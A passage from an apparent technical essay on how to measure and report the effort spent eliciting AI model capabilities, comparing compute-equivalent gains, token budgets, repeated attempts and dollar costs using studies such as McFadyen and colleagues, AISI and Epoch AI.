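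These findings cover models from 2020 to 2023, such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4. Developers now train models before release to reason step by step and use tools, so a prompt asking for such reasoning probably adds much less than it did.

The survey also leaves out most agents. A language model without tools can't run code or browse the web, so no amount of pretraining compute would let it match an agent on a task that requires either. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate in such cases and suggested comparing scaffolds with each other instead. Much of today's safety testing uses agents, for example on hacking tasks, so testers would have to choose a simple scaffold as the baseline and state what it contains.

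In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment, Eli and Joel tried to derive a trend from the survey's results. Such a trend would help anyone who releases or loses control of a model's weights predict how much the model will improve as new techniques appear. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the data were insufficient. They recommend new experiments, including some that measure performance on dangerous tasks directly instead of using the compute-equivalent gain.

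Such experiments would also have to show how gains combine. Three improvements, each worth a factor of 3, would give a factor of 27 if their gains multiplied, but Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain is usually smaller than the product. Gundlach and colleagues tested this for changes to the design and pretraining of small language models. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7, but the changes together produced 7.9. Their experiments didn't cover elicitation, but the result is a good reason to measure the total gain from an elicitation campaign directly.

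### The gain on test A

The hypothetical campaign raised a model's score on test A from 40% to 54%. Suppose the scores of the developer's smaller models from the same family rise 20 points with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The 14-point gain is then equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 10^(14/20) = 10^0.7, or about 5.

The earlier limit of 1.8e22 FLOP for the fine-tuning is based on chips running at peak speed. At a more realistic 4e14 FLOP per second per chip, about 40% of peak, the fine-tuning used about 7e21 FLOP, or 0.007% of the pretraining compute.

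The result depends heavily on the assumed slope, and also on errors in the scores, so an honest report would give a range. If a tenfold increase in compute were worth 30 points, the same 14-point improvement would equal about a 3x gain in compute, but if it were worth 10 points, the gain would be 25x. Even when the slope is exactly right, if the true improvement could be anywhere from 10 to 18 points, the gain could be anywhere from 3x to 8x.

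Even an exact gain wouldn't show how hard the testers worked, so a reader who wants to compare efforts would still need the costs.

### Compute needed to catch up and compute saved

So far, the gain has meant the extra compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one. Davidson and colleagues point out that it can equally be defined as the compute saved, which is how much less pretraining an enhanced model needs to match the plain one.

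On test A, the catch-up gain is 5. To find the compute saved, the testers would have to run the campaign on smaller models until one scored 40%, the original model's score before its campaign. If the campaign adds 14 points at every model size, a model trained with a fifth of the compute would reach 40%, since it scores 26% without the campaign. In that case, the two definitions agree.

The catch-up gain is larger than the compute saved when the enhancement helps large models more than small ones, as step-by-step reasoning often does. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points to the scores of plain models but 28 points to those of enhanced ones. The enhanced score then falls from 54% to 40% when compute shrinks by a factor of 10^(14/28), or 3.2. The campaign has a catch-up gain of 5 but reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 3.2. If the enhancement helps small models more,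 the compute saved is the larger number.

The math verifier's figure of 26 can be read as a lower bound on the compute the 6-billion-parameter model would need to catch up, or on the compute saved for the 175-billion-parameter model.

Gundlach and colleagues use the second definition and treat the gain as a function of compute. They mainly compare the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. According to their fitted curves, an LSTM would need nearly 40 times as much compute to match the prediction error of a transformer trained with 1e17 FLOP. But a transformer would need only about 14 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 1e17 FLOP. These figures are approximate because they come from rounded coefficients, and the first requires extending the LSTM curve well beyond the models Gundlach and colleagues trained.

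The definitions also differ when extra pretraining compute stops raising scores. If plain models never score above 50% on test A, no amount of pretraining compute would let one match the campaign's 54%, so the catch-up gain is undefined. The compute saved can still be calculated, because a smaller enhanced model can match the 40% that the original scored without enhancement.

For the largest models, the compute saved is usually easier to measure, because researchers can train and test smaller models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) did this for pretraining methods by comparing how many training steps small models needed to reach the same prediction error. However, a campaign designed for a large model may not suit smaller models in the same family, and retuning it for each one would take more engineer time.

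The better definition depends on what the reader wants to know. A government estimating when less wealthy developers could reach today's abilities needs the compute saved. An evaluator checking whether an elicited model now performs like a next-generation model needs the catch-up gain, even though that estimate may depend on a guess about a model nobody has trained.

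## The case for reporting each input separately

A dollar total shows how much a team spent on elicitation, and a compute-equivalent gain shows how much the score improved, but neither shows what the team did. Suppose two teams allow a model up to 5 million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many fields. One team allots all the tokens to a single run. The other divides them among ten runs and counts a question as solved if any run is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues compared these approaches, the average score was 41.7% with one run and 60.6% with ten.

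The best argument for publishing hours, tokens and GPU-hours separately, along with an account of how the team used them, is that the same total can be used in very different ways. The 10 billion tokens in the hypothetical campaign could cover two runs of 50 million tokens on each of 100 tasks, or fifty runs of 2 million. On a long task, that choice can determine the result. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so fifty runs of 2 million would probably all have failed.

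### A study that varied only inference

McFadyen and colleagues tested 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, but none took every test. Six of them, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, took the first five tests in the table. AISI had already collected the results for the two hacking tests.

| Test | Tasks | Models | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (jobs done by typing commands) | 86 | 6 | 10 million |
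| SWE-Bench Pro (real software engineering) | 100 | 6 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 6 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard (clinical questions) | 100 | 6 | 10 million |
| HLE, without its multiple-choice questions | 100 | 6 | 5 million |
| Capture-the-flag (short hacking puzzles) | 71 | 10 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones (a 32-step network attack) | 1 | 5 | 100 million |

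On the first five tests, every model used the same simple scaffold, which summarized the older part of the history when the history grew past 130,000 tokens. Each model made five runs per task with feedback on how well each answer had done, and five in which the software only confirmed that it had saved the answer. A run ended when the model used up its tokens or gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Runs with feedback also ended at the first fully correct answer. The hacking tests used a very similar setup, with five runs per task, all with feedback.

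Because McFadyen and colleagues kept the scaffold fixed, their results are evidence about inference, not engineer hours. They describe the scores as a conservative lower bound, since a scaffold built for one test might produce much higher scores on that test.

### What larger budgets added

The study compared the score at the full limit with the score at a typical published budget, or at the largest one where published budgets varied. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

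| Test | Typical budget | Full limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software tests have little headroom beyond typical budgets. That conclusion is easy to misread for TerminalBench, because the full limit was only 1.4 times the typical budget and the score rose almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as it did on FrontierMath. The averages for FrontierMath and HLE are rough, with margins of ±11.0 and ±10.4 points. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so each was worth about 8 points.

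AISI's summary of this research gives a gain of about 25% on the software tests. The baseline is 1 million tokens instead of the top of the published range, so the two figures don't conflict, but each on its own would give a reader a very different idea of how much typical tests miss.

The study counted a curve as flattened if, over the last doubling of tokens, the score was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points for that doubling. Scores flattened earliest on HealthBench, where all six models leveled off within the typical 16,000 tokens. On HLE, every model kept improving past 64,000 tokens, but without feedback only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million. The two oldest models flattened early on FrontierMath, while later ones generally kept climbing. SWE-Bench Pro had no clear pattern. On TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag puzzles, every model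 was still improving at the full limit.

Three of the five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had plateaued, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview was already completing a large share of the steps. Reporting only that a model plateaued would not distinguish these cases.

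### How newer models use large budgets

Newer models usually scored higher at the full limit. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model beats every older one and 0 if release date and score are unrelated. The correlation was 0.94 on capture-the-flag, 0.87 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, 0.73 on HLE and 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro, but only 0.07 on HealthBench. On the first three tests, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. On the other three, that relationship was weak or absent.

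Newer models could score higher because they solve tasks that older models can't, because they solve the same tasks more reliably, or because they need fewer tokens. The study separated these explanations on six tests, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The number of tasks solved at least twice was higher for newer models on all six tests. Newer models also solved those tasks more reliably on five tests and used fewer output tokens on four. Most of the progress therefore came from solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, and a small budget can easily hide both gains.

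AISI's estimates of time horizons on its hacking puzzles depend heavily on the token budget. The horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, it was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI also found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models improved on average, but did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

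### Answers and feedback

The number of answers a model may submit can affect its score more than its token limit does. On SWE-Bench Pro, letting models submit again raised the score by 14.4 points over their first answers, whereas nearly doubling the token limit added 0.3 points. Repeated answers added 17.3 points on HLE, 14.2 on HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath.

Telling the model whether its answer was right helped most on HLE, where repeated attempts added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7. On the other three tests, feedback had no significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

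These gains are based on the best answer from each run. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user who relied on the last answer would benefit less. A record that listed only tokens would omit the number of answers, the feedback and the scoring rule, each of which changed the result on at least some tests.

### One long run or ten short ones

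McFadyen and colleagues also used their runs to estimate the effect of splitting one token budget among several independent attempts. The scores below are averages across models at the full limit, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Test | One run | Ten runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
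| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

On the last three tests, an agent works through many steps with tools, and a short run often ends before the agent makes progress. On these tests, one long run did better than ten shorter ones until the total budget was large enough to give each of the ten a reasonable length. Newer models also gained less from restarts on all five tests. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one, even at the full limit.

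METR (2026) points out that a total also does not show how the tester divided the budget among tasks. A tester can give every task the same budget, or set only an average and spend more on tasks that are harder or on which the model is less confident.

The best way to split a budget among inputs depends on the test, the model and the size of the budget, and a team may have to try several splits to find it. Until then, teams with equal totals can differ considerably in how skilfully they spent the money. This weakens one possible defence of dollar totals, that a competent team will find the best split and so the total still shows what the team could have achieved.

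The comparison matches token limits rather than the tokens the models actually used. On HLE without feedback, about 98% of runs ended because the model kept repeating itself, and only 2% used up their tokens. Almost no HealthBench runs used up theirs. On these two tests, ten runs probably used more tokens in total than one run, so some of their advantage may come from the extra tokens. Evaluators should publish the tokens used as well as the limit.

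The other weakness is the grading. HealthBench has no simple right answers, so a small language model graded the responses, and the study counted any score above 0.38 as a success. When two stronger models checked a sample, the small grader's errors were large, but its scores were too high about as often as too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average. But the best of ten noisy scores tends to be too high, so noise may account for part of the 28-point gain. Noise can't explain much on HLE, where the grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

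METR's NanoGPT trial had a similar problem. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 improved on their best results during their runs, but the final programs were no faster than the starting point when METR retested them.

### Turning turns and hours into tokens

The published limits are in time for TerminalBench and in turns for SWE-Bench Pro, so McFadyen and colleagues converted them to tokens using the counts from their own runs. They averaged the counts for each model, then took the median across models. On TerminalBench, limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours became about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, limits of 50 to 250 turns became 473,000 to 16 million tokens.

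Even within one test, the conversion rate isn't constant. Raising the turn limit fivefold, from 50 to 250, multiplies the tokens by 34. The average rises from about 9,500 tokens per turn to 64,000, probably because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. On TerminalBench, raising the time limit 20-fold multiplies the tokens by only 8, perhaps because many runs finish before the longer limit.

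McFadyen and colleagues used the converted figures only as reference points, to mark typical budgets on their charts and to calculate the gains beyond them. This limited use makes sense because the figures come from their own models running on their own scaffold and servers. A faster server would process more tokens in 3.3 hours, and a scaffold that summarized the history sooner would use fewer tokens over 250 turns. A converted limit also can't show what score another team's agent would have reached with that many tokens.

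The published token limits for HLE and HealthBench covered only the tokens that models wrote, while the study's own limits also covered the tokens they read. This probably makes little difference for short questions, but the two counts can differ greatly for an agent that rereads a long history.

Most publications give too little detail for anyone to attempt such a conversion. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. They found that 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 56% didn't say how many times each task was run. Nearly half didn't state how many answers a model could submit. 93% gave no turn limit and 93% gave no cost limit, though some of these testers may not have set one. AISI asks evaluators to state their token, turn, cost and time limits so that readers can tell a weak model from a tightly restricted test.

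### What tokens, dollars and hours leave out

Noam Brown argued in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, that single-number benchmarks obscure both what models can do and trends that matter for safety. He proposed plotting performance against compute instead. These plots need a unit for compute, and tokens, dollars and elapsed time are each misleading in a different way.

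Token counts cover only inference. In most runs of METR's NanoGPT trial, a token count would have missed the largest expense, the experiments. McFadyen and colleagues leave out the tokens their grading model used. A token from a large model also takes more computation than a token from a small one, so equal counts for different models can represent very different amounts of computation.

Dollar totals can differ even when the work is the same. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reported that OpenAI would offer a priority tier for GPT-5.5 at 2.5 times the standard price. If two teams ran the model for the same number of tokens, one at the standard price and the other on the priority tier, the second would appear to have put in 2.5 times as much effort.

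A dollar cost is also difficult to work out from a token limit. In AISI's hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the $5 per million tokens assumed for the hypothetical campaign, a run that used the whole limit would have cost $250. The gap probably comes from runs that stopped early and from the discounts providers give on history an agent rereads.

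Elapsed time depends on server speed and load, and it doesn't reflect how much work is done in parallel. Ten simultaneous runs finish in about the time of one but may use ten times the tokens. For some threats, though, time is the most important of the three. An attacker who has to finish before the defenders notice may care little about the cost.

An evaluator who keeps logs can publish all three figures for every run with little extra work. Engineer hours take more effort to report because someone has to record them during the campaign.

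### Ranking two campaigns from their ledgers

A serious drawback of separate reporting is that readers often can't tell which of two campaigns was larger. Without conversion rates, one campaign is clearly larger only if it used at least as much of every input and more of at least one, a relation called Pareto dominance. METR applies the same idea to score curves, where an agent dominates humans if it scores at least as high as they do at every level of spending and higher at some level.

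Two invented ledgers show when the rule works. In the first, an institute tests a model in spring and again in autumn.

| Input | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer hours | 200 | 300 |
| Tokens | 4 billion | 9 billion |
| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The autumn campaign was larger, whatever an hour or a token is worth. The second ledger compares the institute with the model's developer.

| Input | Institute | Developer |
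|---|---|---|
| Engineer hours | 500 | 200 |
| Tokens | 3 billion | 30 billion |
| GPU-hours | 0 | 2,000 |

The rule gives no answer here because the institute used more labor and the developer used more of everything else. At the prices assumed for the hypothetical campaign, the institute spent $90,000 and the developer $185,000. If tokens cost $1 per million instead of $5, the institute's total falls to $78,000 and the developer's to $65,000, which reverses the order.

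One campaign dominates another exactly when it costs at least as much at every possible set of prices, and more whenever all prices are positive. So if two different campaigns cost the same at some set of positive prices, neither dominates the other. The rule therefore fails for close comparisons, where a reader most needs help.

Listing more inputs separately makes it harder to rank two elicitation campaigns, because one ranks above the other only if it used more of every input. If a separate coin toss decided which campaign used more of each input, one campaign would use more of all of them in a quarter of pairs with three inputs, and in one pair out of 32 with six. Real campaigns can be ranked somewhat more often than this, because a well-funded team tends to have more of everything.

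A reader can often rank two campaigns without knowing exact prices. In the second ledger, with the same wages and chip rents as before, the developer's campaign is larger whenever tokens cost more than about $1.50 per million. A reader who is confident that tokens cost more than that can rank the two and state the assumption. If only the dollar totals were reported, readers couldn't check how much the ranking depends on the token price.

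Some questions can't be answered without a common unit. A lab deciding whether to hire an engineer or buy more tokens has to convert one into the other, even if the result is rough.

Dominance also doesn't show how well a team used its resources. If the institute's autumn team divided its 9 billion tokens into runs too short to finish the tasks, the spring team may have learned more about the model from its 4 billion.

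## How much the training-compute equivalent varies by task and model size

A common unit could let testers compare kinds of effort that are now recorded separately, but only if it gives roughly the same answer wherever testers apply it. If a technique is worth ten times the pretraining compute on one test and nothing on the next, testers can't use its compute-equivalent gain on one test to estimate its gain on another. The results that Davidson and colleagues collected in 2023 come from models that are now old and weak, but they cover many techniques on many tests, so they are useful for checking how consistent the unit is.

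### One technique on different tests

Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. On tests of factual knowledge, math and questions about time, it beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times as much training compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is more than 20. On question answering, it beat a model with about seven times its training compute. On translation, it didn't improve significantly despite having the translator, so the gain is 1. The figures of 20 and 7 are lower bounds that depend on which larger models the researchers tested, so the gap between them may mean little. Comparing models from different families also adds noise, but the gap between 20 and 1 is too large to dismiss.

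Other techniques in the survey vary as much or more.

| Enhancement | Small gain | Large gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 1 (translation) | more than 20 (facts, math, time) |
| Looking up similar text while predicting the next word | almost none (two of four datasets) | about 43 (Wikitext103) |
| Solved examples in the prompt | about 2 (PhysicalQA, CoQA) | more than 26 (SuperGLUE) |
| InstructGPT | none (many language benchmarks) | more than 3,900 (preference ratings) |
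| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers, plus voting | 6 (GSM8K) | 1,200,000 (MATH) |

Davidson and colleagues caution that a technique with a gain of 5 on one benchmark isn't necessarily as useful overall as five times the training compute. Learning to use a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic, whereas more pretraining tends to help with many tasks.

The InstructGPT figure of 3,900 comes from multiplying two factors from OpenAI's experiments, in which people rated the answers of different models. Fine-tuning on human-written examples raised the ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then raised them more than a 130-fold increase did. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, a factor of about 130, so no direct comparison could have shown a larger gain. The estimate therefore assumes that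 the factor of 30 still holds at 175 billion parameters, and checking that would take a model of about 5 trillion parameters without fine-tuning. A footnote in the same paper uses 4 instead of 30, which gives 520.

The ratings also measured exactly what the reinforcement learning had optimized, so Davidson and colleagues call the metric overly optimistic. The largest gains from reinforcement learning on other tests were above 130, and came on one test of truthfulness and two of summarizing.

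Fine-tuning PaLM on scientific papers produced a model called Minerva. Its fitted gains on four tests differ by more than five orders of magnitude.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science questions) | 5 | 12 |

Voting multiplies the compute-equivalent gain by about 700 on MATH but only 1.2 on GSM8K, though both consist of math problems. The small figures are easier to believe. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva did slightly worse than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without fine-tuning, which had about nine times the training compute. The gain from fine-tuning on those tests must therefore be below 9, regardless of the curve one fits.

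### Flat baseline curves

The very large figures come mostly from tests where extra pretraining helps little. The fitted formula divides the improvement by b, the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, so a small b produces a large training-compute equivalent.

The hypothetical campaign raised the score on test A by 14 points. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 20 points on that test, so the gain was equivalent to using about 5 times the compute. Suppose the campaign also added 14 points on test B, where a tenfold increase adds only 5. That gain would be equivalent to using 10^(14/5) = 10^2.8, or about 630, times the compute.

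| Points added by tenfold compute | Gain equivalent to 14 points |
|---|---|
| 20 (test A) | 5 |
| 5 (test B) | 630 |
| 2 | 10 million |
| 0 | undefined |
| −5 | 0.002 |

The testers spent the same $122,500 and 400 hours in either case. Their work is equivalent to 4e26 FLOP of extra pretraining on test A and about 6e28 on test B, which is hundreds of times more than the largest training runs of 2025 probably used. Errors in b, the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in compute, also matter more on test B. If b is between 4 and 6, the equivalent increase in training compute ranges from about 200-fold to about 3,200-fold.

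A developer who wanted one figure for the campaign would have to average the two tests, and three defensible methods give different results. The arithmetic mean of the gains is about 320. The geometric mean, which treats the gains as multiples, is 56. Averaging the scores first gives a 14-point improvement. The curve rises 12.5 points per tenfold increase in training compute, so that improvement equals a gain of 13.

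The gain is undefined when the baseline curve is completely flat, as it is for agent tasks that a bare model can't attempt. A list of published gains therefore omits some of the cases in which elicitation added the most, such as the survey's examples of agents that play Minecraft or plan and run chemical syntheses.

### Step-by-step reasoning, measured twice

Davidson and colleagues made two estimates of the gain from prompting a model to reason step by step, using different models and mostly different tests. In the first, which used PaLM, the prompt improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than scaling it to 540 billion parameters would have on two sets of arithmetic problems and one test of commonsense reasoning about sports. All PaLM models were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so the prompt was worth about 9 times the training compute. On a letter-joining puzzle, the prompt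 helped more than scaling from 8 billion parameters to 540 billion, a gain of more than 67 times. Most of the other arithmetic and commonsense tests showed smaller gains.

PaLM's largest model was trained on too little text for its size, so Davidson and colleagues conclude that they overestimated the gain.

The second estimate, in Appendix B, uses another group's results for models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. For each of eight datasets, it draws a line through the two models' scores to estimate how large a model without the prompt would have to be to match the 52-billion-parameter model with the prompt. On seven of the datasets, the gain was between 1.2 and 2.

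The eighth dataset, Aqua, gave 0.05, which Davidson and colleagues call meaningless. Without the prompt, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so b is negative, as in the last row of the table of slopes, and the line matches higher scores to smaller models. By the formula, the prompt was equivalent to throwing away 95% of the training compute, even though the prompt helped more on Aqua than on any other dataset and raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. The 0.05 implies that the prompt raised the smaller model's score by about two and a half times as much as the score fell between the two sizes.

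We also can't tell how much of the drop from 9 to below 2 comes from better-trained baselines. The second set of tests was less mathematical, apart from Aqua, and step-by-step reasoning helps most with math. Davidson and colleagues didn't have details of how the second set of models was trained. They expected less undertraining because the models were newer, but assumed that both sizes were trained on the same number of tokens, which would leave the larger one with too little data for its size. If the tokens had instead grown in proportion to size, the larger model would have used about 11 times the compute of the smaller one, not 3.4 times. Every estimate would then be squared, and the range of 1.2–2 would become about 1.4–4, which is still below 9.

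### Larger and smaller models

A gain can also change with model size even when the test stays the same. Small versions of Toolformer, for example, struggled to learn to use tools. Davidson and colleagues report each gain at the scale of the original experiment and avoid extrapolating it to larger models.

Controlled experiments on pretraining methods measure this effect more cleanly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest prediction error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives about 77 times as much. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found a smaller effect for a method that adds layers to a model partway through training. An ordinary transformer needed 1.55 times the compute to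 match it at 1e20 FLOP and 1.8 times at 1.2e21, and they project 2.7 times at 1e25.

Extrapolations like these are sensitive to the scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from their fitted curves that better methods had made pretraining about 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. Changing the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction gives estimates from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 1e16 FLOP. A developer who measures an elicitation gain on small models, because they are cheap to train, and applies it to its largest model risks a similar error.

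Some changes give a similar gain at different model sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four newer components from a modern transformer, the scaling exponent hardly changed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* sorts pretraining methods by whether their gain depends on scale. In its experiments, methods that work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5, while methods that need scale made the smallest models worse and only matched the baseline in larger ones. Nobody seems to have sorted prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods this way, although Gundlach and colleagues note that scaffolds could well depend on scale.

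### Newer estimates

Recent experiments give a much narrower spread than the 2023 survey. Most of the single changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested had a gain below 2. They also compare three fairly close estimates for rotary encoding, a way of telling a model the order of its tokens. One early study found a gain of 1.1 to 1.3, their own experiments gave 1.44, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* put it at 1.7.

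But the range is narrow partly because of what these studies measure. They track prediction error on ordinary text, which falls smoothly with compute, so the baseline curve is never flat. Elicitation targets particular tasks, where scores may jump, stall or hit a ceiling. The controlled studies also examine how to pretrain a model rather than how to draw out the abilities of a finished one.

Even in controlled work, the size of the advantage depends on the comparison. The largest model that Chen and colleagues trained had a 1.8-fold advantage over a standard transformer built with current methods. The same model matched a GPT-3 model from 2020 on CORE, a set of language tasks, with roughly 20 times less compute.

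Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) covers more recent finished models. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of one developer's ordinary models and uses it to estimate how much pretraining compute they would need to match a version trained to reason. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pretraining compute to match o1. Across three tests and several models, this multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

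That range is smaller than Minerva's, but two orders of magnitude is still a lot for a conversion rate. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as high on a mock version of the AIME math contest as on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on the mock contest than on MATH, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photo was taken.

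These estimates don't come from controlled experiments. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and had few data points for each curve. It also left out other improvements in training methods, which may have lowered its estimates. Epoch AI adds that when the gain is very large, the equivalent training run may be impossible because there isn't enough text in the world for it.

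### Combining enhancements

An elicitation campaign usually combines several techniques. On a fitted straight line, multiplying their separate training-compute equivalents gives the correct total exactly when their score gains add. Suppose a better prompt alone adds 8 points and a new tool alone adds 6. Together they add 14 if they fix different failures, but they may add only 9 if they fix many of the same ones.

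| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone (8 points) | 2.5 | 40 |
| Tool alone (6 points) | 2 | 16 |
| The two gains multiplied | 5 | 630 |
| Both together, if they add 9 points | 2.8 | 63 |

The overlap is the same on both tests, but multiplying overstates the combined gain by a factor of less than 2 on test A and 10 on test B.

The survey can't show how common such overlap is, because few papers report results for techniques both separately and together. Its highest gains come from combinations, such as Minerva with voting. A version of GPT-3 that browsed the web and picked the best of several answers had a gain above 220, while browsing alone had a gain of about 13. These figures come from different tests, so their ratio doesn't measure how much picking the best answer adds.

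The shortfall that Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined pretraining methods also appears in a smaller set of changes. The separate gains from the four components they removed from the modern transformer imply a combined gain of 3.55x, but the measured combined gain was 1.33x. They suggest that replacing one part of a modern design with an old one hurts performance unusually badly, which makes each part look more valuable on its own than it was when first introduced. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves raises the combined gain from 1.33x to 2.7x.

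### Whether many noisy estimates are informative together

Davidson and colleagues defend their estimates as a set rather than individually. They conclude that post-training enhancements can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take one or two orders of magnitude more pretraining. They add that researchers can use experiments to identify the most misleading cases, such as those with a flat baseline, and correct or exclude them.

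Pooling estimates helps if their errors are independent. A single estimate of 1.2 million also barely changes the median, and many of the survey's figures are lower bounds, which pull the pooled estimate down. But some errors push many estimates in the same direction, especially choosing favorable tests and using the highest valid gain on each.

Picking the highest of several noisy figures can greatly overstate a technique's gain. Suppose the true gain is 3 on every test, and each measurement is typically off by a factor of 3 in either direction. The highest measured gain would be about 11 from five tests and about 16 from ten. Collecting more techniques wouldn't remove this bias, because each one's figure would have been picked the same way.

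Epoch AI's central estimate of 10 gives the survey some support, since it comes from newer models and several standard tests. But the estimate isn't fully independent because, as Epoch AI notes, benchmarks favor tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the tasks reasoning models do best on.

The aggregate argument is therefore reasonable for a forecaster asking whether cheap techniques often add as much as a much larger training run, at least on tests that suit the techniques. It is much less useful to an evaluator with one campaign and a handful of tests. Excluding tests with flat baselines would make the remaining gains more comparable, but it could also remove the tasks where pretraining has stopped helping and elicitation is the main way left to improve. An evaluator who uses the unit could instead publish each test's gain next to the slope used to calculate it, so that a reader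 who sees 630 also sees that a tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points.

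## How much inference or reinforcement learning equals a given amount of pretraining

A tester can add up the FLOP used for pretraining, fine-tuning and inference, but the sum is a poor guide to how much the model improved. A FLOP of pretraining makes the model slightly better at many tasks for every later user, while a FLOP of inference helps with one answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of fine-tuning in which the model attempts tasks, is scored on each attempt and learns to repeat what scored well. A FLOP of RL mostly makes the model better at the kind of task it practiced.

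The amounts of compute are also very unequal. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as inference, and it covers hundreds of billions of tokens or more. GPT-3, for example, took 3e23 FLOP to train and takes about 3e11 to run once, so training it used about as much compute as a trillion runs (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023, *Trading off compute in training and inference*). In the hypothetical campaign, inference took about 0.01% of the pretraining compute, yet it may account for most of the 14-point gain.

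Researchers therefore compare multiples rather than absolute amounts, asking how many times more inference gives the same improvement as ten times more pretraining. If a tenfold increase in inference adds *a* points to a score and a tenfold increase in pretraining adds *b* points, then ten times more inference is equivalent to 10^(*a*/*b*) times more pretraining. On test A, where *b* is 20, a model that gains 12 points from ten times more tokens has a rate *a*/*b* of 0.6, so the extra tokens are equivalent to about four times more pretraining. As before, flat baseline curves are a problem, because the rate divides by *b*.

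### A board game

The best-known early estimate comes from Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style agents, which combine a neural network that judges positions with a search through possible moves. The network runs once for each position in the search, so inference compute grows in proportion to the number of positions searched. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a 15-fold cut in inference at the same playing strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position. In the terms above, the rate is about 0.85.

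A few seconds of search can replace a large amount of training because the search has to find a good move only in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network's output for every position that might come up.

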